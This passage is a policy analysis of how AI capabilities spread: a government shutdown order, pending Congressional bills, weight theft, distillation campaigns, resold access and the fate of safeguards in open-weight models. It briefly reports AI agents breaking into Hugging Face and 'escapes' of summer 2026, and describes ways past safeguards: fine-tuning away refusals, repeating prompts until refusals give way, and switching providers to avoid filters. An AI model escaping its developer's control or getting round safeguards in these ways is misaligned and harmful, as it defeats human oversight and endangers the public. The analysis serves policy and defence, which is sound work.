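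The order restricted access itself, and the government's legal case for doing so looks weak. The Commerce Department said in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not amount to releasing it, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. A Fable 5 user sees only the model's replies. In January the House passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to extend export controls to remote use of American technology, which suggests that the existing controls do not cover it.

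Commerce's best reply is that a foreign developer can distill a hosted model by sending it huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers. Access can therefore transfer some of the capability even though the weights never move. Harvard Law Review responds with a comparison to ordinary software. A skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards from a finished program to its source code, but the rules on deemed exports exempt finished programs anyway. By the same reasoning, a chat session is probably not a controlled release just because it could be used for distillation.

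The letter also cited a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, but the order applied to citizens of every foreign country, including allies. A company sued on 23 June, and Commerce withdrew the order a week later without settling the question. Export law therefore gives the government its clearest authority over weights a company keeps private, and the controls do not cover published weights.

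### What the shutdown achieved

The order showed that a developer can take a hosted model offline within hours. If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights on 9 June, people would have had three days to download them before the letter arrived, and Anthropic could have complied fully without affecting any of those copies. The dispute also gave the government a better safeguard, which Anthropic could apply to every user at once when the model returned.

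Anthropic might have built the new classifier without a shutdown. But according to Sacks, it had declined to act when officials asked, and the order gave it a strong reason to change its mind.

The order also harmed defenders. Axios notes that losing the models set back allied countries' cyber work, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter supporting Anthropic. Much of this harm came from how broad the order was. The list of 26 June shows that Commerce could have begun with a narrower restriction, at least for Mythos 5, whose few users Anthropic already knew by name. A narrower order for Fable 5, which had hundreds of millions of potential users, would have required identity checks that Anthropic did not have.

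### GLM-5.2 and the risk of driving users abroad

Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that such orders weaken the American position. In their view, when a service vanishes overnight, foreign governments and companies learn that depending on American AI is risky, and Chinese open-weight models are the easiest alternatives to adopt. Their main example is Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which they describe as the market's response the day after the order.

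On 13 June, Z.ai opened GLM-5.2 only to people who paid for its coding service. On 16 June, it published the weights under a licence that lets anyone download, use and modify them (Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*). SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, gives the same date for the weights and quotes Z.ai's promise of "technical access without borders".

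Z.ai had trained the model well before the order and had very probably planned the release too. Codersera's *GLM 5.2 Just Launched*, a launch-day note, reports that Z.ai had released the previous version the same way in March, first to subscribers and later as weights. Z.ai could have changed its advertising in the four days before the weights came out, but it would have released the model anyway.

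Graylin and Rosenwasser's other examples have similar problems. Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen two days after the order, too soon to have built it in response. The national models they cite from Singapore and the United Arab Emirates also use Qwen, but both projects predate the order. Sakana, a Japanese company, did advertise a new model as free of export-control risk. That is reasonable evidence that sellers expected customers to be worried, but not that customers left.

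The OpenRouter figures for Chinese open-weight models are not enough to test the claim, because they measure different things. The figure of under 2 percent for late 2024 is a share of all traffic, while the 61 percent for 2026 is a share of usage among the top models. Neither is dated close enough to 12 June to show a change. OpenRouter's customers can also switch models unusually easily, by changing a line of code. The figures exclude customers such as a bank that pays Anthropic directly or runs GLM-5.2 on its own machines. Testing the claim would require weekly figures for May to July, separated by country, that show where Fable 5's foreign users went.

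Many of Fable 5's customers may have switched only to Anthropic's older models. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that Fable 5 scored 1,587 on a benchmark of business documents, such as spreadsheets and presentations, while Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 1,356 and GLM-5.2 scored 1,266. On the Elo scale, which is also used in chess, these scores mean that Fable 5 would win about 86 percent of comparisons with GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.8 would win about 63 percent. Opus 4.8 stayed available throughout the order, so the nearest substitute for office work was an American, hosted model. A criminal who wanted to avoid monitoring would instead want a model they could run themselves.

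Still, Graylin and Rosenwasser are probably right about the longer term. A foreign government that plans its systems years ahead has good reason to keep a model that nobody can switch off, as the events of June showed. Their argument is strongest against secret orders that cut off all foreigners without notice. A narrow power with published standards would frighten fewer customers, but some would still want a copy because the provider could withdraw the model.

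### The proposals in Congress

Anthropic did not object to a blocking power as such. Days before the order, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that the government should be able to block a model if an outside assessment finds its risks unacceptable, but that the law should guard against political favouritism. The June procedure lacked this safeguard. Later proposals, none of which Congress has passed, go into much more detail about who could block a model and on what grounds.

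Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* on 4 June (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In July they introduced its safety provisions, with many changes, in the U.S. House of Representatives as the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsor the bill, according to the legislative tracker LegiScan.

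*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a separate bill in September but had not published its text. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, announced her own framework on 7 October, which MeriTalk summarises. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that Anthropic has also offered lawmakers a draft.

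| Proposal | Main coverage | Power over a dangerous model | Outside checks | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obernolte-Trahan draft (June) | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Fines of up to $1 million a day for breaking its safety rules | Independent audits | Overrides laws on model development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | Models above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for larger companies | Commerce Secretary can suspend or restrict a model | Annual audits, plus licensed evaluators for the largest companies | Overrides laws on safety disclosure, audits and incident reports |
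| Senate draft (September) | The most advanced models | Government can block release, and the company can go to court | Still in dispute | Overrides state AI laws |
| Cantwell framework (October) | Systems capable of catastrophic harm | Audits must confirm federal safeguards before release | Government and independent testers | Not among its six parts |
| Anthropic draft (October) | Frontier models | Federal judge can suspend a model at Commerce's request | Evaluators registered with Commerce | Overrides certain state laws |

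### Testing and outside evaluators

The FRONTIER Act would not require a developer to get approval before releasing a model. Every developer of a model above the compute threshold would have to publish its risk assessments by the time it releases the model. Commerce could raise this threshold but not lower it, even if developers learn to build dangerous models with less computation.

The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire an evaluator licensed by the Commerce Department. The evaluator would report at least every six months, and its work would include models the company uses only internally. It would have access to staff, systems and unredacted records, and would have to disclose any important limits the company placed on its work. These requirements address a problem from the summer, when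 OpenAI set the limits of the investigation into its agents' break-in at Hugging Face.

Under the bill, evaluators would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard is very hard to apply. An evaluator might have to compare faster drug research with a small chance that the model helps someone start an epidemic, and there is no accepted method for doing this. Evaluators would propose their own methods, and Commerce would approve them. If an evaluator finds a serious weakness, the company must say what it will do about it, but the bill leaves later rules to determine when the company must correct it. The duty to hire an evaluator would begin no earlier than a year after Commerce licenses the first one, so it could be two years or more before an evaluator produces a report.

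The bill's incident rules are a clearer improvement. Developers would have 72 hours to report a "loss of control" of a model, even if no one was hurt. The bill's definition of that term would very probably cover the Hugging Face break-in, which California's SB 53 does not clearly cover.

Cantwell's framework is stricter because auditors would have to confirm that a developer meets federal safeguards before it releases a covered model. This could stop a dangerous release that the FRONTIER Act would only require the developer to describe. The framework also depends much more on having enough qualified auditors, who are already scarce. Anthropic's draft, like the House bill, relies on periodic evaluation. It lets the developer pay the evaluator as long as the payment does not depend on the result.

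### Who may block a model

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must come from a model helping with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

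The Secretary would normally have to give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem, but could skip this in an emergency. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. A final order would need written findings and would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it based on new evidence. Violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

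This procedure is much better than the one Anthropic faced in June, because the Secretary would have to state the conditions for lifting an order. While an order was provisional, a company could get a hearing from Commerce, but a court could review the order only on constitutional grounds. The June shutdown lasted less than three weeks, so a similar one could begin and end under this bill before a court could consider any other objection.

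The bill might not prevent another order like June's either. It makes emergency orders the only way for the federal government to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Lutnick gave a different reason, the danger that foreign military intelligence would use the models. A future Secretary could give the same reason and argue that export law still applies.

Anthropic's draft leaves the decision to a federal judge. Its threshold is similar, but it lists only biological weapons and cyberattacks, not nuclear or chemical weapons. Commerce would have to persuade the judge before anyone suspended the model, which protects better against a political order but adds delay. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, CNA reports. The June case supports Anthropic's preference for a judge, though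 Anthropic is not neutral, since Commerce has already shut it down once.

The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out information that the public can get in a similar form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. Under that exception, Anthropic could not have defended Fable 5 by showing that Kimi K2.7 produced the same exploit. The exception is limited for a sensible reason, since otherwise every developer could excuse its model by pointing to a rival's. But the limit would also let Commerce suspend a hosted model when attackers can download an equivalent, and the suspension would prevent little harm. A company could still argue that the downloadable equivalent makes the help publicly available, because another part of the definition covers only help that is "not publicly available".

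### What would happen to state laws

The fiercest objections to the June draft concerned preemption, the power of a federal law to override state ones. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn the current floor on state AI legislation into a federal ceiling and stop states from dealing with new harms. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but judged it harmful on balance because of its preemption.

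The FRONTIER Act overrides fewer laws. It would prevent states from adding their own duties on safety disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the California, New York and Illinois safety laws as its targets. States could still protect children and regulate how people use AI. State attorneys general could also enforce the federal duties, which matters if a future administration has little interest in doing so. However, the three-year limit in the June draft has been removed.

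Replacing state incident-reporting rules with federal ones looks worthwhile because the federal definition is wider. It looks worse if Commerce writes weak rules, since no state could then impose stronger ones. A House bill still under revision in November would avoid this problem by overriding only weaker state laws.

### The same powers after publication

These powers all work through a company, so their effect on a published model depends on what the company still controls. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act could make a developer take down its download page. The order would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone else who knows of it and acts together with them. It would also apply to fine-tuned, compressed or merged versions of the model, and to later models trained largely on the model's outputs.

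These provisions would stop a company from evading an order by slightly altering its model and renaming it. They would not apply to someone who had downloaded the weights before the order, because a person who runs a copy independently is not acting in concert with the developer. A court would have to decide whether they apply to a platform, such as Hugging Face, that kept distributing the weights after learning of the order.

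The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced after the Hugging Face break-in, would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against a dangerous model (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). Large developers would have to keep the ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down completely, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*. A developer can do this on its own servers but not on the computers of people who have downloaded the model. If courts applied the duty to downloaded copies, no covered developer could lawfully publish its weights. If they applied it only to the developer's own systems, a published model would escape the shutdown power almost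 entirely.

The Senate draft's duty of care would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. It could work through the threat of lawsuits, which might persuade a company not to publish a dangerous model. If the model were published anyway, a court could punish the company, but people would still have their copies.

Rules on how a company behaves remain much more useful after it publishes a model's weights. An evaluator can still inspect the developer's test environment, and the developer must still report when it loses control of a model. Duties to protect weights from theft also still help with every model the company has not published, although they can't undo a theft.

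To control the weights themselves, a government has to act before the developer publishes them. The FRONTIER Act gives the release of weights as an example of a substantial modification. A developer that had offered a model only on its own servers would therefore have to publish a new report, with any further risk assessments, by the time it released the weights. This would give the public warning, but only an emergency order could delay the release.

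Requiring officials to show an imminent risk works badly for decisions about releasing weights. Before publication, attackers do not have the weights and the danger may seem remote. Once someone is preparing an attack with a downloaded copy, the danger is imminent, but an order can no longer remove it. The FRONTIER Act's definition is loose enough that a Secretary might treat a planned publication as an impending risk, but a company would contest that reading. Congress could instead set a lower standard for delaying the release of weights than for shutting down a hosted model, because officials can end a mistaken delay but cannot recall published weights.

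## How capable models spread

The power to delay a model's publication helps only while the developer has the only copy and nobody else can build an equivalent. Thieves can steal the weights, a rival can train its own model on a hosted model's answers, resellers can sell access to people the provider has excluded, and another laboratory can develop the same capability independently. A rule that slows one of these routes may have no effect on the others.

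| Route | Who can use it | Main cost | What they get | Rule that could slow it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | Anyone | Hardware to run the model | The whole model, permanently | A delay before publication |
| Theft or leak | Intruders and insiders, then anyone if they publish the file | Breaking in, or abusing trusted access | The whole model, permanently | Security duties on developers |
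| Distillation | Developers with chips and a model of their own | Collecting answers and training on them | Some of the abilities, permanently | Common defences for all providers |
| Resale of access | Anyone who finds a seller | A fee | Use of the hosted model until the provider ends it | Identity checks |
| Independent development | Well-funded laboratories | Chips, staff and data | A comparable model of their own | Chip controls, agreements between countries |

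### Why nobody can recall published weights

Open-weight models have "no undo button", as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) put it in *Beyond the Binary*. Every copy of a weights file works as well as the original. By the time a developer takes down its download page, other sites may host complete copies of the file, called mirrors. Users can also send the file directly to one another. A court can order a company to remove a mirror if someone finds it and the company is within the court's jurisdiction.

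Users also change the models they download. Many compress a model by storing each weight in fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4, for example, shrinks the file to a quarter of its size, usually with a modest loss of quality, and lets cheaper hardware run the model. Others fine-tune the model or merge it with another. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports that Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and that users increasingly publish modified versions of existing models. Each modified version is a different file, so a platform that blocks exact copies of the original won't catch it.

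In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model only to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted them publicly. Over the next two weeks a programmer got a compressed version running on a laptop, and researchers at Stanford turned the smallest version into a chatbot for less than $600. Meta asked websites to remove the copies, but the weights stayed in circulation.

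Licences give a developer some control over businesses. According to TechInformed, Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 lets anyone use, modify and distribute the weights, but some companies that sell access to the model must first sign a separate agreement. A cloud company that ignores such a term risks its reputation and assets, whereas a criminal group doesn't. Özcan and colleagues note that the Chinese military allegedly used Meta's models although the licence prohibited it.

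### The hardware that large models need

Anyone who copies a model's weights also needs enough memory to run them. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. Even compressed to 4 bits each, they fill 1.4 terabytes. A top graphics card for home computers has about 32 gigabytes, so a hobbyist would need more than 40 of them. Nvidia's Rubin R200, a data-centre chip, has 288 gigabytes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Five would hold the compressed weights, with little room left for the working memory each conversation needs. Most individuals can't afford such a machine, but a company, an intelligence agency or a successful ransomware gang can.

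People who can't buy the hardware can rent it by the hour, or pay a company that already runs the model. Running costs also fall quickly. Gomes cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that the price of using a system as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Much of that fall came from smaller models that could do the same work, so the cost of running Kimi K3 itself will fall much more slowly. According to the index, hardware costs fall by about 30 percent a year, which would cut the cost of running a fixed model to about a third in three years.

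For a while, the largest open-weight models will run mostly in data centres. A federal rule could require American cloud companies to check who rents enough computing power to run one, which would leave the government some control over these models even after their weights are published. The rule would not cover foreign data centres or models small enough to run on a laptop.

### Theft

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research institute RAND, is the usual starting point for this subject. A thief who takes the weights gets the product of everything the developer spent on data, research and computing. According to a summary with the same title by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, RAND identifies 38 distinct methods of attack and estimates which kinds of attacker could carry out each, from opportunistic criminals to the best-resourced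 states.

The report also defines five levels of security. Level 1 keeps out amateurs, level 3 is meant to stop crime syndicates and disloyal employees, and level 5 is for companies that a powerful state has made a priority target. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, guessed that most frontier developers were between levels 2 and 3 and that a few had perhaps begun on level 4. The newsletter *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts them at about level 3. These are outsiders' estimates, but both imply that a determined state could probably steal a frontier model.

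The biggest change since 2024 is that weak attackers can do more. RAND's levels are based on the assumption that only states and a few syndicates have the skill to run long, complicated intrusions. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes individuals running campaigns that would have needed a skilled team a year earlier. In one case, suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters used a single stolen developer credential to take full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, they took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, nearly the size of Kimi K3's compressed weights.

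Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, and a frontier developer presumably guards its weights better than the victims guarded their databases. But if AI gives a criminal gang the abilities of a small intelligence service, security that was adequate against gangs in 2024 is no longer adequate. The escapes of summer 2026 add an internal risk, because a developer's own agents may already have access to systems that an intruder would have to break into.

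An incident in April 2026 shows how unauthorised use of a model differs from theft of its weights. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorised group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview on the day of its limited launch. The group could use the model, but Anthropic still had the only copy of the weights and could cut off the group's access.

Thieves may also want the ideas behind a model, such as techniques that make training more effective. An employee can take these ideas to another company without copying a file, and a laboratory that learns them can build its own model with less computing power.

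METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve companies and finds that weight security is a standard part of developers' own safety policies. California's SB 53 sets no minimum standard for it. A federal law could set one and have testers try to break in. Such a standard would slow research by limiting how many people and machines can access the weights. It is still one of the better rules available, because it applies to a handful of known companies and protects a model for as long as the weights stay private. It matters most while a hosted model can do something that no open-weight model can, since otherwise an attacker could download an open-weight model instead.

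### Distillation

Laboratories routinely distill their own models, training a smaller "student" model on a larger one's answers to make cheaper versions for customers. American companies object when a competitor distills their models without permission. The most valuable training material is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, because the student can learn from it how to reach an answer as well as the answer itself. Distillation copies neither the original model's weights nor its safeguards.

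Anthropic first published figures on distillation attacks in February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. It accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The September misuse report raised the number of laboratories to seven.

| Laboratory | Exchanges, February account | Exchanges, September account |
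|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count, but ran a resale service through a shell company |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
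| SenseTime | Not named | No count, but bought transcripts from data vendors |

In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had held nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude since April (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). The September count is five times as large and covers a partly overlapping period. Either the traffic surged in July or Anthropic missed most of it at first, in which case other counts may also be too low.

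Distillation on this scale is cheap by the standards of frontier AI. If each exchange produced 2,000 tokens at $25 per million, the answers from 151 million exchanges would cost about $7.5 million, plus the provider's charge for processing the questions. Anthropic says the resale networks use stolen credit cards and access keys, which would lower the cost. The laboratory still needs chips to train on the answers, and Anthropic argues that chip controls therefore limit distillation too (reported in Liu, 2026, *Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?*).

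How much capability spreads this way is less clear. Anthropic says its experiments produced large gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. It also found that a student model can get better at dangerous work in biology or hacking even when the exchanges contain little about either, because general reasoning helps with both. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* warns that harmless coding answers may teach skills that apply to attacks. If this is right, a provider can't solve the problem by filtering out dangerous answers.

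Filtering may still protect the most advanced skills. British and American government testers tried Kimi K3 on 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, and it never gained full control of the program, whereas leading US models did so on 20. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Moonshot trained the model largely on Claude's answers, which would contain few advanced exploits because Anthropic's filters block them. That would explain why Kimi K3 does much better on general benchmarks than on this test. Alternatively, Moonshot might have put less effort into hacking skills, and the test can't distinguish between the two explanations.

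Z.ai's campaign is more direct evidence that filters help, but it also shows how a developer can get around them. According to the September report, Z.ai tried to extract cyber skills from Anthropic's Fable while preparing its GLM-5.3 model. It gave up because Fable's safeguards spoiled the results, then switched to another American company's leading model and used Anthropic's older Opus 4.6 to grade the answers. Anthropic says Z.ai's staff chose these two models because they thought their safeguards were weaker. ANI's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that US government testers later judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far.

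A federal rule is well suited to stopping users from switching between American providers to avoid safeguards. One company's safeguards achieve little if a rival sells an equally useful teacher (a model whose answers are used to train another) with weaker ones. A common minimum standard for safeguards on hosted frontier models would remove that option, at least until open-weight models become good enough to serve as teachers, since anyone who runs an open-weight model can collect its answers without limit.

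### The Chinese response to the accusations

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly to the February accusations when TechInformed reported them, and Alibaba had not answered the state-run Global Times when it published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) in June. In that article, Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute, argues that distillation is common throughout the industry and that Anthropic wants to "kick away the ladder" to protect its monopoly. Tom's Hardware reports that several leading Chinese laboratories also reject the broader claim that distillation explains their progress.

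Tian is right that distillation is an ordinary technique, but that doesn't answer the charge that companies used thousands of false accounts to get around a ban. A better objection is that the evidence is mostly Anthropic's own traffic records, which outsiders can't inspect, and that Anthropic has an interest in publicising it because it competes with these laboratories and campaigns for chip controls. But OpenAI has made similar accusations to Congress, and Google has documented attempts to extract Gemini's abilities, according to Just Security, so large-scale distillation very probably took place.

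Some accusations about how much distillation improved the Chinese models go further than the evidence. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to improve Kimi K3. But Fable 5 was available for three days in June and then again from 1 July, which left little time to use it for a model released the same summer. According to Anthropic's September report, Moonshot mainly used the older Opus models.

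### Defences against distillation

Anthropic at first looked for patterns such as thousands of accounts sending near-identical questions. Banning the accounts did not work for long because the networks replaced them. The company later began showing users a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text, added filters to detect attempts to extract the full reasoning, and required proof of identity from suspicious accounts.

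In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* that its newer measures had cut the amount of data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99 percent. The system wrongly flags fewer than one in a thousand requests, according to Reuters' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. OpenAI ran an internal test in which automated attackers tried to recover a model's hidden reasoning. It reports that they succeeded 54 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2 percent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with the new ones.

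These are good results, but the earlier campaigns were so large that even a small fraction of them would be a lot of exchanges. If exchanges fell in proportion, a 90 percent cut to Alibaba's 151 million would leave about 15 million, nearly as many as all three laboratories collected in the February account. A 99 percent cut would leave 1.5 million, ten times DeepSeek's total in that account. Anthropic's estimate also can't include campaigns it has not detected. Providers can hide a model's reasoning but must show customers its answers, so a patient competitor can always learn something from them.

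The defences also cost money. ANI reports that Anthropic turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic from the networks. A provider that checks its customers carefully loses sales to one that doesn't, which is another reason to impose the same duty on all providers.

### Resold access to hosted models

The same networks also sell ordinary use of the models. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, but services known as transfer stations now sell access there by opening accounts under false identities and passing their customers' requests through them. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Gomes argues that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative pushes people into channels that nobody can audit, and this market fits that pattern.

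The customers for resold access to Claude vary widely. A Chinese app studio used it to run more than 4,700 fake dating profiles, which talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. Another customer used it to draft, in about an hour, a grant application for research on live poxviruses at a state-associated laboratory. Some people use resold access without knowing it. Anthropic says that Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its users' requests to Claude in ten days and presented Claude's replies as Kimi's.

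A buyer of resold access gets a very capable model, but the provider's filters still apply and the access can end at any time. Anthropic describes a researcher working on dangerous bird flu viruses who reached Claude through disguised accounts. Filters on the stronger models blocked this work, so the researcher used two weaker models, whose help Anthropic judged mostly clerical. With downloaded weights, the researcher could have removed the filters without anyone noticing.

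Identity checks would make resale harder, and a federal law could require them of every provider and cloud platform that sells frontier models in bulk. Honest customers would give up some privacy, and the checks would miss criminals who use a real customer's identity. In one of the ShinyHunters cases, an attacker used a victim's stolen access key for about three weeks. Resale also helps distillation, because some sellers save their customers' conversations and sell them to laboratories, which then have permanent copies.

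### Independent development and falling compute needs

A laboratory that develops a capability by itself doesn't depend on any American provider, so security duties and identity checks don't affect it, but it does need a great deal of computing power. Gomes cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing performance and China about 15 percent. Chip controls are meant to preserve this gap, and Tom's Hardware reports that a shortage of advanced chips has allegedly delayed Z.ai's releases. The new defences against distillation arrived in the same months as tighter chip rules, so it would be hard to tell which caused any slowdown.

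Better training methods reduce the computing power needed to reach a given capability. Pilz, Heim and Brown, in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), describe two consequences. More developers can afford to reach that capability (the access effect), and the developers with the most computing power can use the same methods to build more capable models (the performance effect). The largest developers will therefore usually discover a dangerous capability first, and others will reach it later at lower cost.

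Suppose that a capability takes 10²⁶ operations today and that the requirement falls threefold each year. After t years it is:

operations needed = 10²⁶ ÷ 3ᵗ

If the computing needed to train a model of a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years. If the price of computing also falls by 30 percent a year, a training run that costs $100 million today would then cost about $5.4 million.

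A threefold fall each year is close to the best-known estimate. Ho and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), found that the computation needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, a factor of 2.8 a year. Their range of 5 to 14 months would put the two-year requirement between about 4 × 10²⁴ and 3 × 10²⁵. They measured how well models predict text, so the trend for a skill such as hacking may differ. Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), add that much of the gain appears only in large training runs, so small developers may have benefited less than average.

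Even at the slow end of that range, the later model falls below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act. California would not require a transparency report from its developer, although the model would be as dangerous as the one the law covered two years earlier. In the threefold example, the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ would still apply, but only for about another month.

A fixed threshold continues to cover the leading developers as long as they keep training larger models, so it works reasonably well for rules aimed at the first developers to reach a capability. It does not track the capability as it spreads. Lowering the threshold every year would fix that, but would cover more and more developers. If it fell by a factor of three each year, within four and a half years it would reach the amount of computation Meta used to train the small Llama 3 8B. The FRONTIER Act would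 not allow any such reduction.

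## What happens to safeguards once weights are public

A fixed compute threshold covers a shrinking share of the developers who can build models with a given capability, so it would help if published models had some protection of their own. How much they have depends on where each safeguard is implemented.

| Where the safeguard sits | Examples | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's service | Monitoring, filters, account bans, withdrawal | Works only on people who still use that service |
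| The model's trained behaviour | Refusing harmful requests | Comes with every copy, but anyone who has the weights can train it away |
| What the model never learned | Leaving dangerous material out of the training data | Comes with every copy and lasts until someone teaches the model the missing material |

### Filters and refusals

Service safeguards are separate from the weights, so they don't come with a downloaded copy. Some developers publish filters alongside their models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. These help businesses that want them, but anyone else can leave them out. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out that OpenAI could reverse an update that made its hosted GPT-4o flatter users excessively, but could not have done the same with the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which has more than 3 million downloads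 a month.

A model's tendency to refuse unsafe requests is stored in its weights, so it is copied along with them. But developers usually teach refusal late in training, when the model already has the knowledge that makes an answer dangerous. This changes how the model responds but leaves most of that knowledge in place, so a little more training can reverse it. OpenAI's researchers tried this before the company released gpt-oss in 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that refusals of unsafe requests fell to nearly 0 percent and that the model kept its general abilities.

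Most criminals are less skilled than OpenAI's researchers, but they don't need that skill to get a model with its safeguards disabled. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have already fine-tuned for this purpose. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that one person can make such a version and many others can download it. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, wrote the framework with Z.ai, the Chinese developer of GLM-5.2.

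Tse and colleagues note that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data also sometimes weakens refusals by accident. A hospital that teaches a model its record format might therefore make it refuse less. Özcan and colleagues warn that standard tests often miss this change.

### What government testers found

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, examined GLM-5.2's safeguards. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when the testers used well-known jailbreaks. But the model never refused on 10 tasks in which it worked as an agent to develop an exploit.

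The likely reason is that the exploit tasks did not sound malicious. A security engineer checking an employer's software would make much the same request, so the request alone is not enough to identify an attacker. The provider of a hosted model can also check the customer's identity and earlier requests. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models CAISI tested, but less often than the other Chinese models.

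The safeguards on Moonshot's larger Kimi K3 also did not prevent it from attempting exploit development or offensive cyber operations, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In one of ten attempts, it completed a simulated attack on a company network that had no active defenders. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's cyber tasks, mostly those involving reverse engineering, but repeating the request a few times got past the refusals.

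Chinese developers can improve their models' safeguards. In 2025, NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, found that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for American models. About a year later, GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, refused most such requests, although the two tests are not directly comparable.

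CAISI left the models' trained refusals in place throughout testing, so its results measure only how easily someone can misuse the models through prompts, and CAISI describes those results as a lower bound. A federal rule that set a minimum refusal rate would have the same weakness, because inspectors would test the file the developer uploads, while a determined attacker would use a modified copy.

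### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Removing a model's refusals does not help an attacker if the model never learned the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens.

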